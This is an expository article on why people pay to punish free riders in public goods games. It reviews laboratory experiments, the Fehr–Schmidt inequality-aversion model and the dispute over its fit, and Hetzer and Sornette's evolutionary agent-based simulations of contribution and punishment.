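# Other-regarding preferences and the evolution of altruistic punishment

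## The public goods game with punishment and the puzzle it poses

Altruistic punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who contributed too little to a common effort, with no material return. People do this in laboratory experiments even when they know they will not meet the other person again. Economists often trace it to an other-regarding preference, which depends on other people's payoffs or conduct as well as one's own payoff. Such preferences include dislike of being worse off than others, dislike of being better off, reciprocity (answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm), altruism and spite. Any of these might explain why a person punishes, except perhaps altruism, since punishing hurts someone. But they do not explain how people came to have such a preference, when acting on it uses up resources that someone concerned only with their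 own payoff would keep.

Evolutionary models address that further question. Much of what follows concerns the work of Moritz Hetzer and Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich. In *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2009) simulated a population of agents playing a public goods game with punishment. They gave every agent the same type of preference, let contributions and punishment evolve, and compared the outcome with how students had played the game in the laboratory.

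### The game

Four players each receive 20 units of money. They simultaneously choose how many to put into a common project, and they keep the rest. The experimenter multiplies the total in the project by 1.6, the return factor $g$, and splits the result equally. Each unit contributed therefore pays 0.4 units to every player, including the contributor.

A player's profit is what the project pays them minus what they put in. Contributing one more unit changes a player's profit by $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total profit by 0.6. If all four players contribute all 20 of their units, each makes 12. If one contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider makes 24 and the others make 4 each. A player who contributes all 20 units alone loses 12. So a player who cares only about money contributes nothing, and four such players make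 nothing, although each could have made 12.

The punishment stage comes next. The players see what each of the others contributed, and each may spend units to reduce another player's payoff. In the standard version every unit spent takes three units from the target, a punishment effectiveness $r$ of 3. With $m_i$ for player $i$'s contribution and $p_{ij}$ for the units that $i$ spends on punishing $j$, the profit for the round is

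$$\pi_i = 0.4\,(m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4) - m_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}.$$

In a single round, this second stage should make no difference to players who care only about their own earnings. Contributions are already fixed, so punishing someone only loses the punisher money. Nobody punishes, and because everyone foresees this, the possibility of punishment gives them no reason to contribute. The argument extends to any known number of rounds by backward induction. Nobody punishes or contributes in the last round, whatever happened earlier, so players in the round before cannot influence it and have no reason to punish or contribute either, and so on back to the first round.

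Experimenters run the game in two main ways. In the partner treatment, the same four people stay together throughout. In the stranger treatment, the experimenter draws new groups every round. Punishment among partners has a fairly ordinary explanation, at least if the players doubt that everyone in the group is selfish. A punished free rider may contribute more next time, and the punisher receives 0.4 units of every extra unit for as long as the improvement lasts. Among strangers, the punisher still pays to punish, but Sigmund (2007) notes that punishers know a reformed free rider's later contributions will benefit only others. This makes punishment harder to explain in the stranger treatment, which is why the evolutionary models focus on it.

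### Three experiments

Hetzer and Sornette take their data from three experiments, the first of which took place at the University of Zurich in early 1996. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between groups. Seventy-two students played among strangers and 40 among partners. The computer shuffled the display order of the other members' contributions, so even partners could not track an individual from round to round.

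Average contributions, out of 20 units, were as follows.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in both treatments, and in the last round 75% of strangers and 53% of partners contributed nothing. With punishment, 82.5% of partners were contributing their whole endowment by the end. Strangers never settled on a common level, and their most frequent choice in the last round, 15 units, accounted for only 14% of decisions. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as the option was removed. Players could not yet have learned from experience in the new condition, so they evidently expected others to punish.

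The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the other three, the more punishment that player received. Players who gave more than the average received little punishment. Partners who had contributed 14 to 20 units less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, and each point destroyed a tenth of the target's earnings from the first stage. Punished players usually contributed more afterward. Among partners, 89% of those who had room to give more did so in the next round, by 4.6 units on average, which was worth about 1.8 units a round to each of the other members. Among strangers, 78% did so, by 3.8 units, which benefited the members of their next group.

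Punishment in this experiment destroyed less per unit spent as it got heavier, instead of following the standard ratio of three units destroyed for each one spent. This matters for the experiment's later use as data. A first punishment point cost one unit, and ten points cost 30. Against a free rider with 44 units, a first point destroyed 4.4 units, while ten points from a single punisher destroyed all 44, or about 1.5 per unit spent. In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2013) treat the effectiveness as roughly 3, which is fair for light punishment and too high for heavy punishment.

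The other detail is that players in the stranger treatment could meet again. With 24 people in a session, the chance of facing the same three opponents in the next round is about 1 in 1,800, but the chance of meeting one particular opponent again is 3 in 23. Some players might therefore have punished in the hope of benefiting from a later meeting. In the longer working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) addressed this with two further sessions of 24 students each, who played six rounds with punishment and six without and knew that they would never meet anyone twice in the same condition. Free riders were punished as heavily as in the ordinary stranger treatment. High contributors did nearly all of the punishing, and some punished even in the final round. Contributions were slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

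Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002, used the same strict rule against repeated meetings and fixed the effectiveness of punishment at 3. Students from the University of Zurich and ETH played six rounds without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell in the rounds without punishment. With punishment, according to Sigmund, they climbed quickly to almost 100%, both among strangers and in lasting groups. In the earlier experiment, strangers' contributions had levelled off at around 60%, and only partners had come close to contributing the full 20.

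Punishers could still have been trying to teach someone a lesson, perhaps in the vague hope that better behaviour would spread through the room and eventually benefit them. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) tested this explanation by delaying when some players learned of their punishment. The study recruited 132 students from Boston-area universities, used the standard parameters, and formed new groups every round. After each round, 44 students learned how much punishment they had received. The other 88 found out only after ten rounds, so punishing them could not change their conduct within those rounds. Everyone saw the contributions in every round. (Hetzer and Sornette's 2013 paper mistakenly says the contributions were hidden.) Most of the students played a second set of ten rounds under the same rules.

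In an average round, the share of players who punished someone was about 13 percentage points higher when punishment was hidden than when it was visible, and nearly a third still punished in the last round. Players contributed 60 to 65% of their endowment when punishment was hidden and 35 to 45% when it was visible. One of the article's numbered results reverses the comparison of punishment, but the regressions clearly show that players punished more when it was hidden.

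Whether hiding punishment raises contributions is less certain. Only two sessions had visible punishment, and one of them had roughly the same contributions as the hidden-punishment session held that day, which had the lowest contributions of the hidden-punishment sessions. The mix of participants in each session may therefore account for part of the gap. The experiment also had no condition without punishment, so it cannot show how much the prospect of punishment added to contributions. It does show that people pay to punish even when they cannot expect to teach anyone anything, a finding the evolutionary models depend on.

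As expected, most punishment went to low contributors. Depending on the session, 78% to 98% of it went to someone who had contributed less than the average of the other three, and in 67% to 93% of cases the punisher had contributed more than that average. When punishment was hidden, a player who contributed ten units less than the others received about 2.2 extra units of punishment and lost 6.6 units as a result; when it was visible, the player received about one extra unit. Fudenberg and Pathak note that most but not all punishment in the 2002 experiment also fell on low contributors. Pooling the three data sets, Hetzer and Sornette found that spending on punishment rises roughly in proportion to the gap between the punisher's contribution and the punished player's, and they gave their agents this rule.

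People do not punish everywhere as they do in Zurich and Boston. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants in different places. In some of them, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some places this cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation. A model that reproduces the Zurich and Boston data explains one pattern of human punishment, in which contributors punish free riders.

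### Why selection should remove punishers

People who punish strangers may be doing what they want. Utility measures what an agent wants, so someone who is angry at a free rider can gain utility by spending four units on revenge. Selection acts on fitness, which determines whose traits spread. In these models fitness comes from material profit, and the satisfaction of revenge adds nothing to it. An other-regarding preference therefore solves the puzzle about utility but not the one about fitness. Fehr and Gächter made the same distinction. They looked for the immediate source of punishment in the emotions, and did not try to settle the evolutionary reason why punishers exist.

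The simplest mathematical model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share $x_i$ of the population changes at the rate $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, where $f_i$ is the strategy's fitness and $\bar f$ is the population average. If a strategy always has lower fitness than another, its share therefore shrinks relative to the other's and it eventually vanishes.

When three players contribute all 20 units and the fourth contributes nothing, an effectiveness of 3 gives the following profits.

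| What the contributors do | Free rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | – | 4 |
| One of them spends 4 units | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| One of them spends 10 units | −6 | −6 | 4 |
| All three spend 4 units each | −12 | 0 | – |

The first part of the puzzle is that a punisher earns less than the free rider. A lone punisher who spends 4 units ends up 12 behind. To draw level, the punisher has to spend 10 units, half of the endowment, which leaves both players with a loss while free riders in groups without a punisher still make 24. Punishers who are rare in a population can therefore hardly gain on free riders. They would need the free riders to start contributing, and among strangers the proceeds of that go to other people. When punishers are common, three of them together can push the free rider well below themselves at a moderate cost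 to each, as the last row shows, but punishers somehow have to become common first.

The second part of the puzzle remains even when there are many punishers. A contributor who leaves the punishing to others, called a second-order free rider, gets the same income from the project and saves the cost of punishing. Wherever there is someone to punish, the second-order free rider earns more than a punisher in the same group, here by exactly the amount the punisher spends. Selection should then replace punishers with contributors who do not punish, and once the punishers have gone, free riders should replace the contributors. Hetzer and Sornette concede in their 2013 paper that an act that lowers the fitness of both parties might look more like spite. They keep the word "altruistic" because the act raises the relative fitness of everyone else in the game, including second-order free riders.

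One possible solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Elster (2005), reviewing research by Fehr and his collaborators, saw punishment as a possible way to solve the second-order free rider problem. In both the 2000 experiment and the Boston one, however, the players never learned who had punished whom, so they could not have singled out the second-order free riders. Fear of being punished for not punishing therefore did not sustain punishment in these experiments.

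Another response is that punishing strangers needs no adaptive explanation of its own. On this view, human psychology evolved in small groups where people met repeatedly and punishing benefited the punisher, and people now carry the habit into laboratory games with strangers, where it brings them no benefit. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, accept that selection would work against people who cooperate and punish in one-off encounters if this account were right. They reject it, chiefly because people distinguish repeated from one-off encounters. With punishment available, partners, who stayed in the same group, contributed about 95% of their endowment, while strangers contributed 60 to 70%. In the Zurich data, strangers still punished, but less than partners did. Each unit by which a player fell short of the others' average brought 0.24 punishment points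 among strangers and 0.42 among partners.

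## The types of other-regarding preference and when each one calls for punishment

A self-regarding person cares only about their own payoff. An altruistic person also values what other people receive, and gives up some of their own payoff if others gain enough from it. A spiteful person gives up some of their own payoff to reduce other people's. A reciprocal person wants to help those who have been kind and hurt those who have been unkind. An inequality-averse person dislikes unequal payoffs, while an inequity-averse person dislikes payoffs that are out of line with contributions.

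Self-regarding players never punish in a one-off encounter. Altruists mind the target's loss as well as their own, but they might still punish in the hope that the free rider will contribute more to later groups. That hope cannot explain the hidden punishment in the Boston experiment.

A spiteful player gains from the target's loss. If they value each unit that someone else loses at $w$ units of their own money, punishing at an effectiveness of 3 is worthwhile whenever $3w > 1$, whoever the target is. Spite therefore gives no reason to single out free riders, who received most of the punishment in Zurich and Boston. A reciprocal player can make the same calculation, except that $w$ is positive only for people who have behaved unkindly, which includes free riders but not fellow contributors.

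### Inequality and inequity

Hetzer and Sornette explain the difference between inequality and inequity with two partners who contribute 70% and 30% to the success of a project and receive 50 units each. If the partner who contributed 70% is inequality averse, she has no complaint because the payments are equal, but if she is inequity averse, she minds getting only half of the proceeds when she contributed more.

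The example works only because it counts the payments without subtracting what each partner put in. Profit in the public goods game does subtract the contribution, so until someone punishes, a player who contributes more than the others always earns less than they do. Inequality and inequity therefore bother the same people at first, and bother different people only after punishment has changed the profits.

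Both kinds of aversion have a disadvantageous form, an advantageous form and a symmetric form that combines the two. In the 2013 paper, each agent compares its contribution $m_i$ and profit $\pi_i$ with the averages for the other three group members, $\bar m$ and $\bar\pi$. The agent is dissatisfied under these conditions:

- disadvantageous inequality aversion: $\pi_i < \bar\pi$
- advantageous inequality aversion: $\pi_i > \bar\pi$
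- disadvantageous inequity aversion: $m_i \ge \bar m$ and $\pi_i \le \bar\pi$, and the two are not both equalities
- advantageous inequity aversion: $m_i \le \bar m$ and $\pi_i \ge \bar\pi$, and again not both equalities.

Symmetric inequality aversion also allows a small tolerance around the average, within which the agent is content. A self-regarding agent ignores the others and is dissatisfied when its profit is lower than in the previous round. (In the 2009 preprint, it is dissatisfied when its profit does not cover what it has to consume.)

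Suppose three players contribute 20 units each and a fourth contributes nothing. If we apply the conditions to the profits that result from different amounts of punishment, we can see who would be dissatisfied.

| Punishment | Disadvantageous inequality | Advantageous inequality | Disadvantageous inequity | Advantageous inequity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: contributors make 4, free rider 24 | Contributors | Free rider | Contributors | Free rider |
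| One contributor spends 10: punisher and free rider make −6, the others 4 | Punisher and free rider | The other two contributors | Punisher | Nobody |
| All three spend 4: contributors make 0, free rider −12 | Free rider | Contributors | Nobody | Nobody |

In the last row, the free rider ends up 12 units behind everyone else. Inequality-averse players object to this gap just as they objected to the free rider's lead, but inequity-averse players accept it because the person who contributed least now earns least. Inequity-averse players can accept any amount of punishment that leaves the free rider behind.

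These conditions are all-or-nothing, so an agent that is one unit behind reacts in the same way as an agent that is 20 behind. A dissatisfied agent also does not work out whether punishing would improve matters. Hetzer and Sornette stress in the preprint that the aversion in their model is not a term in a utility function. Dissatisfaction only prompts an agent to change its behaviour at random, and selection then determines which changes persist.

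### The Fehr and Schmidt function

Economists more often write such concerns into a utility function, which represents how much weight a player gives them relative to money. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple one in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They call the preference inequity aversion, but in Hetzer and Sornette's terms it is inequality aversion, because it is a dislike of unequal payoffs regardless of what each person contributed. Fehr and Schmidt treat equal payoffs as fair because subjects enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random.

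With $x_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $n$ for the number of players, utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

The player compares their own payoff with every other player's separately. The weight $\alpha$ applies to every unit by which someone else is ahead, and $\beta$ to every unit by which someone else is behind. Differences between the other players do not matter to the player. A self-regarding player has $\alpha = \beta = 0$, and a player who minds being behind but not being ahead has $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta = 0$.

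With two players, someone with $\beta = 0.5$ who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $\beta = 1$ they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they assume that $\beta$ is below 1. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ dollars, which is 1.25 dollars when $\alpha = 4$.

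Fehr and Schmidt also assume that $\beta$ is never negative and never larger than $\alpha$. They base the second assumption on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which people ranked ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, but less strongly. The first assumption excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but argue that they would hardly change the outcome of the games in the study.

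Whether players contribute willingly depends on $\beta$, the weight they put on being ahead of others. In the standard game, contributing one unit costs a player 0.6 units of money. If everyone else contributes, it also keeps the player from getting one unit further ahead, which is worth $\beta$. So only players with $\beta$ of at least 0.6 want to match the others' contributions, and even they stop if they expect to be exploited. With four players and no punishment, one player with $\beta$ below 0.6 is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where nobody gains by changing only their own contribution.

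### When punishing pays

Suppose that three players have contributed 20 units and the fourth nothing. Nobody has punished yet, and one contributor considers spending a unit on it. The free rider would lose three units and the punisher one, so the gap between them would shrink by two. But the punisher would also fall one unit behind each of the other two contributors. The change in utility is

$$\Delta U = -1 + \frac{\alpha}{3}\,(2 - 1 - 1) = -1.$$

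The gains and losses in fairness cancel, and only the cost remains. However much a contributor hates being behind, punishing alone never pays.

The cancellation is exact because the effectiveness of punishment, 3, equals the number of other players. Each unit spent lowers the punisher's payoff by one unit relative to each of the three others and lowers the target's payoff by three. If effectiveness were 4, a lone contributor with $\alpha$ above 3 would punish. At 5, an $\alpha$ above 1.5 would be enough.

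Things change if the other two contributors are punishing as well. They have already paid, so a contributor who holds back is ahead of them. Spending a unit still closes the gap to the free rider by two, and it now also removes one unit of unwanted advantage over each fellow punisher:

$$\Delta U = -1 + \frac{2\alpha}{3} + \frac{2\beta}{3}.$$

Joining in is worthwhile when $\alpha + \beta$ exceeds 1.5. If only one of the other two punishes, the punisher catches up with one contributor but falls further behind the other, so $\alpha + \beta$ must exceed 3.

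These results agree with the condition that Fehr and Schmidt derive for any group size. With $c$ for the cost of taking one unit from the target and $n'$ for the number of punishers, each of them is willing to go through with it if

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha) - (n'-1)(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Setting $c = 1/3$ and $n = 4$ gives the thresholds below. Punishers stop once their payoff equals the free rider's, because punishing more would put them ahead. The table therefore also gives the amount each punisher has to spend to equalize payoffs.

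| Contributors who punish | Condition for each of them | Spending by each | Final profit of punishers and free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never met | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | $\alpha + \beta > 3$ | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | $\alpha + \beta > 1.5$ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A self-regarding player who expects two or three others to punish does better by contributing, since full contributions would give everyone a profit of 12. If the threat of punishment gets everyone to contribute, nobody has to punish.

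Dislike of being ahead supports punishment, even though a punisher starts out behind. It makes people uncomfortable about leaving the cost of punishing to others, which discourages second-order free riding. Someone with $\beta = 0$ can still be a punisher, but needs an $\alpha$ above 1.5 even when both other contributors also punish. Dislike of being ahead is not enough by itself, because a player with $\alpha = 0$ would need a $\beta$ above 1.5, and $\beta$ is limited to 1.

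Even a strongly inequality-averse contributor punishes only if they expect others to punish too. Suppose three contributors each have $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If each expects the other two to punish, all three do. If each expects to be the only punisher, none of them punishes, and none would prefer to have punished alone. We therefore cannot predict whether a person will punish from the type and exact strength of their preference alone.

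Contributions are uncertain in the same way, because any common level from 0 to 20 can be an equilibrium when a group contains enough willing punishers. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on 20, the only outcome in which everyone is treated alike and nothing is wasted. The partners in Zurich mostly did, and the strangers did not. This difference is consistent with the model but does not follow from it.

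A player's incentive to punish also depends on how their contribution compares with the others'. If four players contribute 20, 20, 10 and 0, the one who gave 10 earns less than the free rider but more than the two who gave 20. Spending a unit on punishing the free rider shrinks all three differences, so it raises this player's utility when $\alpha + \beta$ exceeds 1.5, even if nobody else punishes. Under this function, middling contributors therefore have more reason to punish alone than the most generous ones. In the Boston experiment, however, players who had contributed more than the average of the other three did most of the punishing.

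### Comparing with the average, and judging intentions

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar theory in 2000, in which people compare their payoff with the group's average instead of with each member's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt object that this leaves no reason to punish the free rider in particular, because a contributor who earns less than the average can lower the average by punishing anyone, including another contributor. In the standard game, punishing doesn't even narrow the contributor's gap from the average. With profits of 4, 4, 4 and 24, the average is 9 and a contributor is 5 below it. If the contributor spends one unit on punishment, their profit falls to 3 and the average falls to 8, so the gap is still 5, whoever they punish.

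Hetzer and Sornette's agents also compare themselves with an average, that of the other members. The objection about targets does not apply to them, because each agent can punish only members who contributed less than it did.

*An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) sets an agent's utility equal to the sum of the differences between its own profit and that of every other group member. Hetzer and Sornette present this as a generalisation of Fehr and Schmidt's function, of Bolton and Ockenfels's theory and of Matthew Rabin's theory of reciprocity. But being ahead raises an agent's utility in their formula and lowers it in Fehr and Schmidt's. An agent that maximises its relative profit is competitive, and in groups of four its utility is equivalent to spite with $w = 1/3$. At that weight, punishing with an effectiveness of 3 leaves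 the agent's utility unchanged. Hetzer and Sornette deliberately set aside the distinction between utility and fitness, arguing that it makes no difference in these games.

In Rabin's 1993 theory, people want to reward someone who meant to be kind and punish someone who meant to be hostile. They judge the intention by whether the action gave them less than a fair share. The utility function therefore has to include a player's beliefs about other people's intentions. Rabin modeled this only for two players who move at the same time, so his theory doesn't cover a public goods game with four players. Other economists have since extended the approach. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out to keep their model manageable, but they suggest reading $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as a rough stand-in for intentions, since people usually infer bad intentions from unequal results.

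Inequality aversion and reciprocity both give a player reason to punish an ordinary free rider, who chose to contribute nothing and ended up with more money. They differ when the low contribution was not the free rider's choice, or when punishing would not narrow the gap in earnings. An inequality-averse player still minds a gap that arose by accident, while a reciprocal player may want revenge even if it leaves the gap as wide as before. A reciprocal player also doesn't need others to join in the punishment, because they aren't bothered by ending up with less than the other contributors.

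Fehr and Schmidt think altruism and spite are worse as general explanations. Altruism is consistent with giving money away, but not with how differently the same people behave when punishment becomes available. Fehr and Schmidt see a similar problem with David Levine's theory, in which people are altruistic or spiteful to varying degrees.

### The dispute over how well the function fits

To test their function, Fehr and Schmidt chose values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ based on the ultimatum game and applied them to other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player refuses any share below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, so refusals are evidence of how much people mind being behind. Offers are some evidence of $\beta$, because people who dislike being ahead offer more. Fehr and Schmidt settled on the following distribution.

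| Share of people | $\alpha$ | Smallest share accepted | | Share of people | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | | 30% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | | 30% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | | 40% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | | | |

This distribution implies that only 2.6% of groups could sustain contributions in a typical public goods game without punishment. That roughly fits the evidence from a dozen sets of experiments, in which 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, the distribution implies that 61% of groups contain the players needed to sustain full contributions. Fehr and Schmidt called this a rough match with the Zurich experiment, where about 80% of players contributed everything in the last round.

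In *Experimental economics*, Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked (2010) used research on inequity aversion as a case study of why the field needed stricter standards. Fehr and Schmidt replied that the critics had by then withdrawn two earlier charges, one of which may have come from a misprint in the 1999 article. The remaining charge was that Fehr and Schmidt had not really derived their numbers from the ultimatum game, and that those numbers did not explain behaviour in four other games. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended the evidence and called the critique "deeply flawed". In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that the data did not support the claims for the theory and that neither reply had disputed their facts.

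The 1999 article's result depends heavily on the exact values chosen for $\beta$. An offer of half the money shows only that the proposer's $\beta$ is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt gave all such people a $\beta$ of 0.6, which is exactly the minimum for contributing willingly when each unit returns 0.4. Had they chosen 0.55, which fits the offers equally well, no group would have met their conditions for full contributions, and the 61% would have become zero. They also assumed that the people with the highest $\alpha$ have the highest $\beta$, and acknowledged that this was not fully realistic.

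The 61% figure also depends on the assumption that each unit spent on punishment takes five units from the person punished, which Fehr and Schmidt considered typical of the light punishment in the Zurich experiment. At that rate, one person with $\alpha = 4$ can police a group alone. If each unit takes only three, a group needs either two such people or three with $\alpha$ of at least 1, and the same calculation gives 20%.

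Fehr and Schmidt proposed a stricter test, which estimates each person's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in one game and then checks whether those values predict the same person's behavior in another. Agreement between averages is much weaker evidence, since different people could produce the matching results in each game.

Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a review of the evidence that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and only a minority are purely self-interested. How strongly people dislike inequality is less certain. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function. The mean $\alpha$ was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean $\beta$ was 0.331. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution has almost the same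 average $\beta$, 0.315, but its average $\alpha$ is 0.85, nearly twice as high.

The averages from the meta-analysis give an $\alpha + \beta$ of about 0.8, roughly half of what a contributor needs to join two others in punishing a free rider. Someone with those values would join only if each unit spent on punishment destroyed about six. The function can therefore explain punishment that destroys three units per unit spent only if the punishers dislike inequality far more than average. Even in the 1999 distribution, where a tenth of people have an $\alpha$ of 4, only about one in 20 four-person groups would contain two such people.

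## How the simulated agents punish, learn and are replaced

In Fehr and Schmidt's function, whether someone punishes depends on how strongly they dislike inequality. Hetzer and Sornette's simulated agents have no parameter for the strength of this dislike. They punish by a fixed rule, and their preference only determines when they change how much they contribute and punish. The first of the pair's two 2013 papers, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, describes the fullest version of the simulation.

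Each agent has a contribution $m_i$, a propensity to punish $k_i$ and a type of preference. To test one preference at a time, Hetzer and Sornette gave every agent in a run the same type. All agents start by contributing nothing, punishing nobody and owning nothing. They play in groups of four, with the same return factor (1.6) and punishment effectiveness (3) as in the laboratory. The runs covered thousands of independent groups and lasted 10 million periods.

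The algorithm never moves agents between groups. The agents resemble strangers only in that they remember nothing about each other's past conduct, so they cannot bear a grudge or try to teach anyone a lesson. But a punisher and a free rider who both survive meet again in the next period. If the free rider happens to contribute more later, the punisher gets a share of the proceeds, which a punisher in the strict stranger experiments could not expect. In the second 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette suggest thinking of one period as roughly a lifetime containing many encounters. That fits that paper's equations better than the simulation, in which agents live for about 160 periods on average.

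### One period, from contribution to replacement

At the start of each period, each agent contributes $m_i$ units to the project, the same amount as in the previous period unless the trait $m_i$ has changed. Agents form no expectations about what the others will do. The project pays out as in the laboratory, but the agents have no endowment of 20 units to divide, and they can contribute any non-negative amount. In some of the 2009 runs, contributions started at around 50.

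Next, each agent punishes everyone who contributed less than it did, in proportion to the shortfall:

$$p_{ij} = \begin{cases} k_i\,(m_i - m_j) & \text{if } m_i > m_j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent with $k = 0.25$ that contributed 10 units spends 2 units on punishing a member who contributed 2, and 0.5 units on punishing a member who contributed 8. The targets lose 6 and 1.5 units, respectively.

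Darcet and Sornette had already used this rule in *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*. They defended it as a first-order approximation, since almost any smooth relation between shortfall and punishment looks like a straight line over a short enough range. But shortfalls in the laboratory game can be as large as 20 units, the whole range of possible contributions, so this argument is weak without data. In the three experiments, average spending on punishment did rise roughly in proportion to the shortfall, which gives the rule some support. Darcet and Sornette also had a more general formula in which people punish others for receiving more as well as for contributing less. They dropped the part about receiving more for the public goods game, where everyone receives the same return from the project.

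The linear rule fixes who punishes whom, so an agent cannot single out a second-order free rider. Evolution determines only how much agents punish. The rule is the same for every type of preference, so an agent that dislikes being ahead punishes the same way as one that dislikes being behind if they contribute the same amount and have the same $k$.

After punishment, each agent's profit $\pi_i$ follows from the same formula as in the laboratory game. The agent adds this profit to its wealth $w_i$, which serves as its fitness, and then has to consume part of that wealth. Everyone in the group consumes the same amount, the group's average profit or a tiny minimum $c_{\text{fix}}$ of 0.0001 units, whichever is larger:

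$$c(t) = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \pi_j(t),\; c_{\text{fix}}\right), \qquad w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) + \pi_i(t) - c(t).$$

An agent therefore saves only if it earns more than its group's average. As long as that average is above the minimum, whatever one member saves in a period comes out of the other members' wealth. Four agents who each earn 6 get no richer than four who each earn 1. Cooperation brings no evolutionary reward in itself, because agents consume the whole gain and groups do not compete with each other.

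Agents can then change their traits. If an agent's preference condition holds, it adds a small random number to its contribution and another to its propensity to punish:

$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad k_i(t+1) = k_i(t) + \kappa,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ are equally likely to take any value between −0.005 and 0.005. If the condition does not hold, both traits stay as they are. All types except the self-regarding one also change their traits when their profit falls below $c_{\text{fix}}$, whether or not they have anything to object to in the distribution of profits. Hetzer and Sornette found that the width of the interval made no difference to their results as long as it was symmetric around zero.

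Finally, an agent whose wealth has dropped below zero dies, and a newborn takes its place. The newborn's traits are

$$m_i(t+1) = \tilde m(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad k_i(t+1) = \tilde k(t) + \kappa,$$

where $\tilde m$ and $\tilde k$ are averages over the survivors, weighted by their wealth. If the three survivors have 6, 3 and 1 units of wealth and propensities to punish of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the newborn starts within 0.005 of 0.24. In runs where two types of preference compete, the newborn inherits one of the two, with a probability equal to that type's share of the survivors' wealth, give or take 0.005.

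Hetzer and Sornette use the genetic term "crossover" for this averaging, but a newborn here gets a blend of all the survivors' traits, while genetic crossover recombines separate pieces from two parents. Blending makes the members of a group more alike. A newborn's traits can fall only slightly outside the survivors' range, so a group has to reach heavy punishment gradually. Agents also pass on changes they made during their lives, which fits customs that children learn from adults but not genes. Hetzer and Sornette intend the model to represent genes and culture evolving together over tens of thousands of years.

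Hetzer and Sornette published results from the version in which agents die when their wealth runs out, but they also tried two other ways of deciding who dies. In one, the poorest member of each group dies with a fixed probability per period, which they varied between 0.0001 and 0.01. In the other, all agents have the same lifespan and a new generation replaces the whole population at once, so wealth affects only how much an agent contributes to the next generation's traits. In both variants, agents start with enough wealth to keep them from falling below zero. They report essentially the same results for all three versions.

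### A preference that only prompts change

The seven types differ in what makes an agent change its traits. As before, $\bar m$ and $\bar\pi$ are the average contribution and average profit of the other three members.

| Preference | The agent changes its traits when |
|---|---|
| Self-regarding | $\pi_i(t) < \pi_i(t-1)$ |
| Inequality aversion | $\pi_i < \bar\pi - l$ or $\pi_i > \bar\pi + l$ |
| Disadvantageous inequality aversion | $\pi_i < \bar\pi$ |
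| Advantageous inequality aversion | $\pi_i > \bar\pi$ |
| Inequity aversion | either of the next two conditions holds |
| Disadvantageous inequity aversion | $m_i \ge \bar m$ and $\pi_i < \bar\pi$, or $m_i > \bar m$ and $\pi_i \le \bar\pi$ |
| Advantageous inequity aversion | $m_i \le \bar m$ and $\pi_i > \bar\pi$, or $m_i < \bar m$ and $\pi_i \ge \bar\pi$ |

The tolerance $l$ is very small. Hetzer and Sornette tried values from 0 to 0.0025 units.

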